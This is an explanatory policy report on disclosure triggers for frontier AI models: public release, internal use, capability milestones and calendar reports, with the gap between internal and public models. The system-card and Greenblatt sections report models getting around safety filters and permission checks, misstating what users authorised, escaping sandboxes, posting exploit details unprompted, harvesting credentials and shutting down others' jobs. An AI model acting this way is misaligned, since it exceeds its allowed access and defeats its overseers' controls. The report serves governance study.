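# When Frontier AI Developers Must Disclose: Public Release, Internal Use and Capability Milestones as Triggers

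## From training to release, and the parts of a disclosure duty

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually use a new model internally before they release it to the public, and they may never release it. A disclosure duty requires the developer to tell someone outside the company what the model can do, what risks it carries and what safeguards the company has put in place. Most transparency duties take effect at public release, but other rules and proposals set an earlier date or one unrelated to release. If disclosure is due only at release, a company may use a model for real work for months before outsiders know anything about it.

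### The stages of a model's life

Developers start work on a model by collecting text, images and other data, filtering out harmful content and removing duplicates. The next stage is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, states that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

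Developers learn something about a model's strength even during pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, as a tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss doesn't capture what the model learns later, though. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. According to Kaplan, models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest assistants in this stage. Developers alternate between this kind of training and tests until the results satisfy them, so training has no clearly fixed end.

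Some of the tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how they test for severe risks and what they do about the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or make further disclosures.

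Developers do some of their testing after a model is already in use. Anthropic gave itself a 24-hour window to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, before letting staff use it widely. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites that window as an example of a step worth disclosing. A day is enough to catch gross misbehaviour and probably not much more, so a developer learns much of what it knows about its model while people are already working with it.

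Internal use then begins, sometimes followed by access for a few outside partners. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview went to Anthropic's staff in late February 2026 and to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April. General release means that customers or the public can use the model, through an app or a programming interface, or by downloading the weights. At that point the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, capabilities, risks and safeguards. Developers keep changing the model after release by fine-tuning it, connecting it to new tools and fixing problems that users run into. Changes come faster inside the company. Delaney and colleagues describe short-lived variants and experimental alterations that can add up to a noticeably riskier system even when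 each change looks minor.

### What counts as internal use

Internal use, which many authors call internal deployment, here means using a model for real work inside the company that built it. This includes engineers giving the model their coding tasks, but not benchmark runs.

Definitions of internal deployment differ, and the differences matter once a legal duty depends on them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, counts a system only if it is available exclusively to its developer. Charnock and colleagues reject that test because it leaves out models that are sold to the public but also do sensitive work inside the company. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks": AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining the company's core infrastructure.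 Delaney and colleagues include unreleased models, and also internal versions of released models if those versions have enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

That last addition covers the "helpful-only" variants that developers commonly keep, which comply with every request because the company has left out the training to refuse. The public never gets such a variant, even though it may share a name with a product that millions of people use. The product's release date therefore doesn't apply to every model the company runs under that name.

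### Why developers use a model themselves first

Part of the reason is ordinary caution. Delaney and colleagues describe the weeks or months before a release as a time of safety testing, evaluation and iteration. A company's own staff are also convenient early users, a practice the industry calls dogfooding. Stix and colleagues point out that a developer may learn what its system can do, good and bad, only because employees happen to discover it in their work.

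The other major reason is that the model can help build its successor. Automated AI research is the use of AI models to build and improve AI models, by writing training code, preparing data, running experiments and reading the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems are increasingly building the next version of themselves. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2, which was more capable than anything it had on sale and which its researchers were already using heavily to write software and automate engineering.

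Stix and colleagues argue that this gives a developer a motive to hold a model back. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour these companies have, so a company whose model multiplies that labour gets further ahead. If it sells the model, its competitors can use it too. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the public evidence for this conclusion was thin when they drew it in April 2025, and developers still earn their money by selling access, which gives them a reason to release. But the incentive to hold a model back grows with the model's skill at research, so it should be strongest for the models outsiders would most want to know about.

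A developer's internal lead is the gap, in time or capability, between its best internal model and its best public one. A long lead doesn't have to be secret, since a company could hold a model back for a year but publish its test results in the first week. A disclosure duty is meant to reduce secrecy, whether or not it also changes the lead.

### Trigger, deadline, content and recipient

Any disclosure duty has four parts. The trigger is the event that puts the duty into effect. The deadline is how long the developer then has to disclose. The content is what the developer must disclose, and the recipient is whoever gets to read it.

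The scheme proposed by Delaney and colleagues has all four parts of a disclosure duty. The trigger is the internal use of a system that is riskier than anything the developer has released, if the developer's earlier argument for safety no longer holds. The content is a new safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The deadline is 14 days, and the recipient is the regulator. A report is also due every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

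Legislators and researchers have four main kinds of trigger to choose from:

- **Release.** A release-triggered duty falls due when the developer makes a model available to the public or to customers.
- **The start of training or of internal use.** An internal-use trigger makes disclosure fall due when the developer's own staff or systems start using the model for real work; a rule can also reach back to the start of training.
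- **Capability.** A capability-triggered duty falls due when a developer first finds that a model has reached a stated level of ability, released or not.
- **The calendar.** The developer reports on fixed dates, every quarter for example, on whatever models it then has.

The second kind has support from inside the industry. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a developer starts developing a new model or moves to deploy one internally. A developer could keep that assessment private, so this isn't yet a duty to disclose, but a disclosure duty could use the same events as triggers. A duty can also combine triggers. Charnock and colleagues would have developers report after any significant change in how they use internal models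 or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, though they leave the exact meaning of "significant change" to future work.

A deadline of zero means that the disclosure must be ready when the triggering event happens, as with a system card on release day. A reporting lag is a fixed delay that a rule allows between the trigger and the disclosure. A waiting period is a time after training during which the developer may not use the new model for a stated purpose, such as improving its successors.

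The choice of document affects what a disclosure contains. A system card covers one model, usually at release. Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosures attached to system cards can miss internal work that didn't feed into the released model, such as ongoing research or the evaluation of other systems. A risk report periodically assesses the risks from all of a developer's models and may include unreleased ones; Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on how it covers unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues sort the information worth having into four categories: what the internal models can do, what the company uses them for, which safety measures apply to them, and who inside the company decides and has access. Their priorities include how far the internal models' abilities diverge from those of the public ones.

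A developer can safely tell some recipients more than others. The usual candidates are the public, a regulator and a trusted outside assessor, and Charnock and colleagues suggest a high-level public report alongside confidential detail for regulators and assessors. An outside assessor who works within the company, with access close to that of an employee, is called an embedded evaluator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists this arrangement among five principles for legislation and says Anthropic has begun it. An embedded evaluator could learn of a new model on the day staff start to use it, months before the public does.

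### An example with dates

To compare when each trigger would apply, suppose that a developer finishes training a model on 1 February 2027 and that its staff start using the model for real work a week later. On 1 March, a test first shows that the model has reached one of the capability thresholds in the company's safety framework. The company releases the model to the public on 1 June, without giving partners early access.

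| Date in 2027 | Event | Days from first internal use | Days from first observed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Training ends | −7 | −28 |
| 8 February | Internal use starts | 0 | −21 |
| 1 March | A test first shows a threshold capability | 21 | 0 |
| 1 June | Public release | 113 | 92 |

The undisclosed period is the time during which a recipient could have known about the model and didn't. There are two ways to count it:

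undisclosed period = disclosure date − date of first internal use

or

undisclosed period = disclosure date − date of first observed capability

If the developer discloses at release, the undisclosed period is 113 days counted from the start of internal use on 8 February, or 92 days counted from 1 March, when a test found the dangerous capability. The earlier date suits someone worried about what the model might do inside the company, or what employees might do with it. Someone concerned about one particular danger will count from 1 March, although the model may well have had the capability since training ended.

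Each recipient has its own undisclosed period. If the developer tells a regulator on 22 February and the public on 1 June, the regulator waits 14 days from first internal use and the public waits 113. Counted from the capability test, the regulator's figure is −7 days, because the report arrived a week before the test. That report can't have contained the finding, so the regulator will need a second one to learn of it.

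For a developer that uses all the time a rule allows, the count from internal use splits into two pieces:

undisclosed period = (trigger date − date of first internal use) + reporting lag

If release is the trigger and there is no lag, the first piece lasts the whole 113 days, and the developer controls its length. If the developer delays the launch to 1 September, the undisclosed period grows to 205 days, and it has not broken the rule. If it never releases the model, the rule never requires a disclosure. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, which as of April 2026 it did not plan to put on general sale, but a duty triggered by general release would not have required it to.

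A rule-maker therefore has to decide which event triggers the duty to disclose and how long the developer then has to do so. Adjusting one does not always make up for the other. For the invented model, an internal-use trigger with a lag of 113 days gives the same disclosure date as a release trigger with no lag, but only because the company released the model on 1 June. If the company had never released it, the internal-use rule would still have required disclosure on that day, while the release rule would have required none.

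## How far internal models run ahead of public ones

Delaney and Acharya warned in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) that the gap between AI companies' internal and public models could widen as progress sped up, and that some important systems might never be released. The dated cases up to mid-2026 don't show a steady widening. The evidence from autumn 2026 points more clearly towards one, and Anthropic's decision in November to pause general releases will probably widen the gap at that company for as long as the pause lasts.

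### Cases with dates

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and launched it on 14 March 2023. In between, the company tested the model, tried to make it misbehave and worked on its safeguards. The gap was 195 to 225 days, depending on the day in August when training ended.

The best-dated recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It had been available internally for at least six weeks by then, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, so staff had it by 24 February at the latest. About 150 organisations also had access to the preview from April, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June, when AFP published *Anthropic Opens Most Powerful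 AI Model To Public With Safeguards* (2026). Anthropic still kept Mythos itself restricted because of its cyberattack capabilities.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. Amodei was answering a critic and listing decisions that had cost the company money, so he had a reason to stress the length of the wait, but his dates roughly match the other accounts.

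Other models are known to have existed by a certain date, but their release dates are unknown. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Delaney and Acharya noted at the end of August that the company would not release it for months. Anthropic's Model 2 was in heavy internal use when the company described it in August 2026. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

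| Model | In existence or in use by | Announced | General release | Time to general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | Not by 28 August 2025 | At least 4 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (internal use) | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | At least 105 days |
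| Anthropic's Model 2 | August 2026 (internal use) | August 2026 | Not when announced | Open |
| Research version of Claude | November 2026 (internal use) | November 2026 | Not by 24 November 2026 | Open |

On these figures, the wait in 2026 was about half as long as in 2022–23. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4 count starts at the end of training, while the Mythos count starts at first internal use, which may come days or weeks later. The Mythos count also ends with the public release of a sibling model, and the cyber abilities of Mythos itself were still not publicly available after 9 June.

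Gaps that are still open are a bigger problem for anyone looking for a trend. A gap can be measured only once it ends, so the longest gaps of 2026 may be among those still open. Models that a company never announces don't appear in the table, and there may be many of them. Delaney and Acharya recount that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Most were presumably minor variants, but outsiders wouldn't have known the number without the leak.

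### Converting weeks into capability

A lead in time matters more when progress is fast. The simplest conversion is:

capability lead = rate of progress × lead in time

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise by about 1.6 points in six weeks (14 × 6/52), and by about 4 points in the 15 weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5.

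These numbers are averages, and the actual lead varies because models improve in steps. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 13 weeks, each 3.5 points better than the last, and uses each one internally for six weeks before releasing it. Its best internal model is then 3.5 points ahead of its best public one for six weeks of each cycle, and there is no lead for the other seven. The average lead over the cycle is 3.5 × 6/13, again about 1.6 points. A regulator who wants to know what a company has internally at a given time should care about the size of the step, which the formula leaves out.

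Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend set by Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's capability index, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores don't match Epoch's exactly. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company fitted a trend of 13.6 points a year to its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, or about five months.

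Mythos Preview's lead over the models customers could buy was even larger. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and the trend line rose another 2.3 points before the company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Mythos Preview was about 8 points ahead of the best Claude model on sale, which equals seven months of ordinary progress. For a six-week period, the formula predicts 1.6 points, a fifth of that lead.

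Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was only 1.0 point above the old trend. That cut the lead to about 4.5 points, or four months of progress, and Anthropic did not release a Mythos-class model to the general public until June. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models that April would have thought the company was almost exactly on its usual trend.

A single index also averages over skills. Mythos Preview stood out most in cybersecurity, so its lead there was probably larger than the overall score suggests. After June the public had a strong general model, but the gap in cybersecurity had hardly closed, because Anthropic was still holding back Mythos over its cyber skills.

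These two cases don't show that capability leads grew between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, because GPT-4 was also a jump. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before the public did.

Better evidence indicates that each week of lead now represents a larger gain in capability. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports on a review by METR, an independent evaluation group that Anthropic let examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the same were true of the index, which is an assumption, a six-week lead would equal 3.2 points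 and a 15-week lead about 8. A developer's capability lead would then double within a year even if its release schedule stayed the same.

### Why the gap might grow

METR's researchers believed that AI's own help accounted for much of the speed-up. Most predictions of a widening gap assume this feedback from unreleased models to their successors. Mythos Preview is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic attributed that jump to human research and Opus 4.7 stayed close to the old trend. Opus 4.7 is also weak evidence against it, because it followed so soon after Mythos Preview that the earlier model had little time to contribute. METR's later finding is stronger evidence because it draws on the company's internal records and covers a whole year.

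Misuse risk lengthens the gap more directly. According to Amodei, the lack of strong enough cyber safeguards delayed the release of the Mythos class, even though the models already existed. If each generation is harder to make safe than the last, the wait will grow even at a company that wants to sell as soon as it can.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models that were "far more powerful" than the public ones and had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Mills also reported that unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's most serious security incidents.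 Some of the people involved were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some were debating whether to train new ones at all.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but they are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" is also not quantified. The strongest public evidence is what the models have produced, namely the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the solutions an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate to hundreds of mathematical problems. These results show that the models are very good at mathematics, but measuring their lead would require running the public models on the same problems, with the same human help and computing budget.

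The companies' replies to Mills suggest longer waits before public release. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), the pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harm. It therefore has no fixed end date, and its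 length will depend on how quickly Anthropic improves those systems and how strictly it judges them.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model, and the two decisions are easy to confuse. Nolan (2026) is headlined *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but most of the article is about training. Ortutay reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions).

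The release pause and the training delay affect the lead differently. The pause withholds finished models from the public, but Anthropic's staff can still use them. They evidently will, since the company is also adopting a 14-day waiting period before each new frontier model may help improve its successors. If internal progress stays on the 14-point trend, each month of the pause adds about 1.2 points to the lead, or 2.3 points if the rate has doubled. The training delay postpones the next model for both staff and customers. By itself, it should narrow the lead a little, because public models get time to catch up.

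The six-week delay probably won't narrow the gap between internal and public models by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Even if it were several times higher, a pause on releases lasting a month or two would widen the gap by more than the delay narrows it.

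During the pause, a disclosure duty triggered by release won't require Anthropic to disclose anything about its newest models. The pause covers only general release, so Anthropic could still give selected partners a model that the public can't use, as it did with the 150 organisations in April.

### What holds the gap down

Competition has so far limited how long a developer can hold back a model. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A developer that holds a model back for four months should therefore expect a rival to be selling something similar by then. Amodei thinks roughly this happened with Mythos, and wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Chinese developers take longer to catch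 up, but Amodei puts them rarely more than six to 12 months behind. In October 2026, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software vulnerabilities. That was no more than about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model.

Amodei's complaint is consistent with the argument of Stix and colleagues that a company gains by keeping a strong model to itself, because the two concern different advantages. Anthropic lost sales and market standing while it waited, but its engineers could use Mythos Preview throughout. A company will hold models back for longer once the research benefit is worth more to it than the lost sales.

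Competition also shortens the gap only if some company releases its model. If Anthropic and OpenAI both conclude that their best models are too dangerous to sell, neither puts pressure on the other to release, and that pressure has to come from companies further behind. The public's wait would then be closer to Amodei's six to 12 months than to the 15 weeks of the Mythos case. This is probably the most plausible way for the gap to grow much longer. According to Mills, the two companies have been having similar debates.

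The need for revenue also pushes developers towards release, but perhaps less strongly than one would think. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which gives it room to wait, and Ortutay reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading can't show that investors welcomed the delay, because the same essay contained plenty of other news, but they plainly didn't panic. Mills also suggests that developers could keep their strongest models internal and still earn money from them by selling products built with them, for business, science or mathematics.

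### The predictions so far

Some of what Delaney and Acharya foresaw in 2025 has happened. They expected that some important systems might stay private, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. They also suggested using the time before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which cybersecurity firms could find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers got the same tools. Anthropic did much the same in April, when it gave the preview to partners working on cyber defence.

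Their account of the motive is harder to check. They expected companies to withhold models to keep a research advantage over competitors, but in 2026 the companies cited safety and security. The two motives look alike from outside because either would lead a company to use a strong model heavily in-house and release it late. They may also coincide, since a company that sincerely worries about misuse still gets the research benefit while it waits.

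Two completed intervals from two companies are too few to establish whether the gap between internal and public models is widening or narrowing. They do show that leading developers have waited three to seven months before release, and Mythos Preview was more than half a year of progress ahead of its maker's products after only six weeks of internal use. The case for a growing gap in late 2026 rests on METR's estimate, accounts from anonymous employees and a pause that had only just been announced. Together these make a growing capability lead more likely than not, but nobody can reliably quantify it from public evidence.

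Secrecy about internal models makes it harder to judge how far ahead they are, because it lets rumours spread. Nolan reports that in the days before Amodei's essay, industry insiders were sharing a rumour that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed it, and some experts thought the claims were exaggerated or based on mistakes. People outside the company had no good way to tell who was right. Developers could easily reduce this uncertainty by stating in every system card when staff first used the model for real work and how it scored against the best public model on that day.

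## Disclosure at public release

Several of the largest developers promised to publish system cards for their new models before any law required them to. Their record of publishing these cards, sometimes late, already provides evidence of how well public release works as a trigger for disclosure.

### How a developer produces a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos allows more of those requests, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

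While a model is in training, Anthropic saves copies of it, called snapshots, and tests several of them. It bases its final view of the risks on the version it intends to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots. Most results in the card come from the final snapshot, except those from slow tests. The experts who tried to plan biological and chemical attacks with the model mostly used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, so Anthropic probably had some of its most important evidence before the final version existed. Outside testers also try various versions, and Anthropic considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. It then publishes the card alongside the model.

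The card includes a fair amount about the months before launch. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic found it working around safety filters and faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. All this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs, and Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Some training exercises had also accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and it went on to do so in other exercises.

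An outside tester also caught the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. The tester then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same exploit. Customers had been using Fable 5 for 12 weeks when this card came out.

Anthropic's card also gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so the undisclosed period, when staff had the finished version before launch, can't have lasted more than about three months.

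### Anthropic's 2025 proposal

In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed making system cards compulsory for the largest developers. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million or annual research or capital spending of around $1 billion. Each company above the threshold would have to publish its safety framework, certify that it was following it, and publish a system card at deployment. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply.

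Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require a company to publish a system card when it deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one. The card would summarise the tests, results and safeguards required by the company's own framework. The company could leave out trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would endanger the public or the model's security, but it would have to briefly identify and justify each omission. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, subject to a "right to cure" that gives the company 30 days to fix the problem.

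The outline doesn't define deployment, so it is unclear when disclosure is due if partners get a model before the public does. The right to cure also loosens the deadline. A developer could launch a model with no card, publish one within the 30-day cure period and probably pay no penalty. The card could therefore come up to a month after launch, or later if the 30 days start only when an official complains.

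### Why release is a convenient trigger

Outsiders can see when a model is released, so they can tell when its model card is late. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. Reporters were asking about the missing card by 2 April, and a week later Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, contrasted the omission with Google's own promises. If the duty to disclose had started with internal use, no reporter would have known that a deadline had passed.

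Another point in favour of public release as a trigger is that the industry has already accepted it. Google and other leading companies pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. Google made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California has since passed a law requiring disclosure at public release.

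Disclosure at public release adds little work, because a developer has to test a model anyway to decide whether to sell it. It also gives the developer a reason to do the tests properly. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, argued in April 2025 that developers will be more reluctant to skip tests if they must admit it publicly.

A system card published on launch day also reveals nothing about unannounced products, because competitors learn that the model exists from the launch itself. It describes the version that people will use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly all the significant incidents during internal use involved earlier versions, and the company changed its training in response. A card written in the first week of internal use would have been out of date within about a month.

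### Late, thin and outdated cards

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, about three weeks after launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the six-page card "meager" and "worrisome". Google said it had tested the model before release, but Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* had pointed out that without a card nobody outside the company could tell whether it had run any safety evaluations.

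Google seems to have defined release differently. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would follow only after the 2.5 series became "generally available", and the March version was officially a preview. Google published the longer report in late June, about three months after the public first got the model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that 60 lawmakers accused the company in August of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company had already called any suggestion that it had broken them "inaccurate".

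Earlier in 2025, OpenAI also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card. Critics called Meta's card for Llama 4 that spring short and vague. The pledges were voluntary, so bad press was the main penalty. Anthropic's proposal might not have added much in Google's case, because a three-week delay fits within the 30-day right to cure.

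A model card published on time can still go out of date when the developer updates the model. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls this "documentation drift". Its main example is an update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored much better on benchmarks. Anthropic didn't explain what had changed and kept the model's old name, so many developers started calling the new version Claude 3.6. ARI found the same problem with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2.

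CDT worries more about small updates to released models, which can add up just as changes to internal models do. Anthropic's wording ("a substantial and new capability") would miss such gradual change, because no single update has to meet that threshold. CDT suggested reports at regular intervals as well as at major releases.

Anthropic has since improved on its 2024 practice. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) has a changelog, and the company revised the text after launch when it changed the model's safeguards. Some corrections take longer. In the September card, Anthropic disclosed that an outside firm had mislabelled some security test results in earlier cards as coming from runs without extended reasoning, when the models had been using it.

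### Greenblatt's objections

In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, which the AI safety group Redwood Research published on 27 August 2025, Greenblatt argues against using release as the trigger, though he accepts that it is the natural choice. His main objection is that a release trigger would have large downsides even if every company complied, rather than that companies publish late.

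Tying disclosure to public release can lead to rushed work, because launches are complicated and companies are in a hurry. Greenblatt expects companies to finish anything that could block a launch on time, however much quality suffers, and safety researchers to waste effort in the scramble. In May 2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (Greenblatt, 2025) noted that Anthropic had loosened a security standard about a week before announcing that it had put the corresponding protections in place. The standard no longer covered theft of a model's weights by employees with any access to the systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor. Although this was a security rule, the same pressure would apply to disclosure rules.

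The 2026 cards contain signs of haste too. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card a day after publishing it, partly because it had attributed a quotation to the wrong model. It corrected the Fable 5 card on 25 June, 16 days after launch, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" where the body of the card had "very low". Most readers would look for that conclusion. More seriously, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card that late in its evaluation it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

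The best reply is that a company badly wants to launch on time, so it has a strong reason to finish a disclosure due that day. Google published after launch and took three weeks to produce six pages, which seems worse than a long card with some mistakes. Work done before internal use can be rushed too. Anthropic concluded that its 24-hour check before staff got Mythos Preview had steered testers towards the most blatant failures and missed the most concerning behaviour. Greenblatt thinks an internal-use trigger would make the rush worse. His objection is convincing about quality, but allowing a few extra weeks after launch, with a firm deadline, would address most of it. He suggests something similar, although he prefers quarterly reports.

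Greenblatt thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from internal use, and he adds that someone could steal a model's weights before launch. If he is right, a model card published at launch comes too late to matter much.

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case in his favour. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use before it published the card. In one test, a researcher's simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message. The model succeeded, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. In other cases it took credentials from the memory of running programs and shut down colleagues' evaluation jobs when a researcher had asked it to stop only one. Anthropic wrote that it had not known the level of risk when it first let staff use these versions. The public found out 42 days after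 internal use began, when most of the versions involved were obsolete.

Greenblatt's own post contains a partial answer. If progress is slow and continuous, and safeguards have some margin, the card for the last released model is decent evidence about the next one. This reasoning fails when capabilities jump, which is when outsiders would most want a warning. It works reasonably well for Fable 5.1, a moderate improvement on a model already on sale, but it worked badly for Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of anything Anthropic then sold.

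A card published on launch day is much more timely for addressing misuse by customers, because most of that danger starts when customers get access. The strength of Greenblatt's objection therefore depends on which danger the rule is meant to address.

If the rules apply only at release, people may conclude that unreleased models are safe. Greenblatt suspects that even people who know this is false would start to act as if it were true. His example is Anthropic's safety framework at the time, which imposed stronger security only after the evaluations it required before release, although thieves could target the weights as soon as training produced them.

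The later evidence is more encouraging, at least from Anthropic. In 2026 the company introduced its check before internal use, and it now reports what its monitoring of staff use finds. The November card also has a section on behaviour during pilot use, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in a review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic evidently paid attention to risks before release even though it habitually published at release. Other developers may be less careful, but a rule could require every card to include a section on internal use, which makes this the easiest of Greenblatt's objections to address.

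Greenblatt thinks the lack of any duty to disclose unreleased models matters mainly when they are far ahead of public ones, for instance by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, which is short of that threshold. But if internal progress is now twice as fast as it was in 2025, even a company that started with no lead would reach the threshold after six months without a release.

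A release trigger needs some kind of backstop for unreleased models, because a company that wants to hide something can otherwise avoid or delay disclosure. Defenders of the trigger can point out that Anthropic published a card for Mythos Preview without putting it on general sale, but that was voluntary, and another company could decline. They can also argue that most strong models have a descendant that is sold, and that its card can cover its ancestors, but the company decides when the descendant comes out. Greenblatt proposes a backstop for unreleased models that are clearly more capable than the public ones and have been in internal use for some time.

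A commenter on the post argued that requiring risk assessments only before deployment makes release less attractive. In the commenter's view, this could increase the chance of a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors without the public knowing about them.

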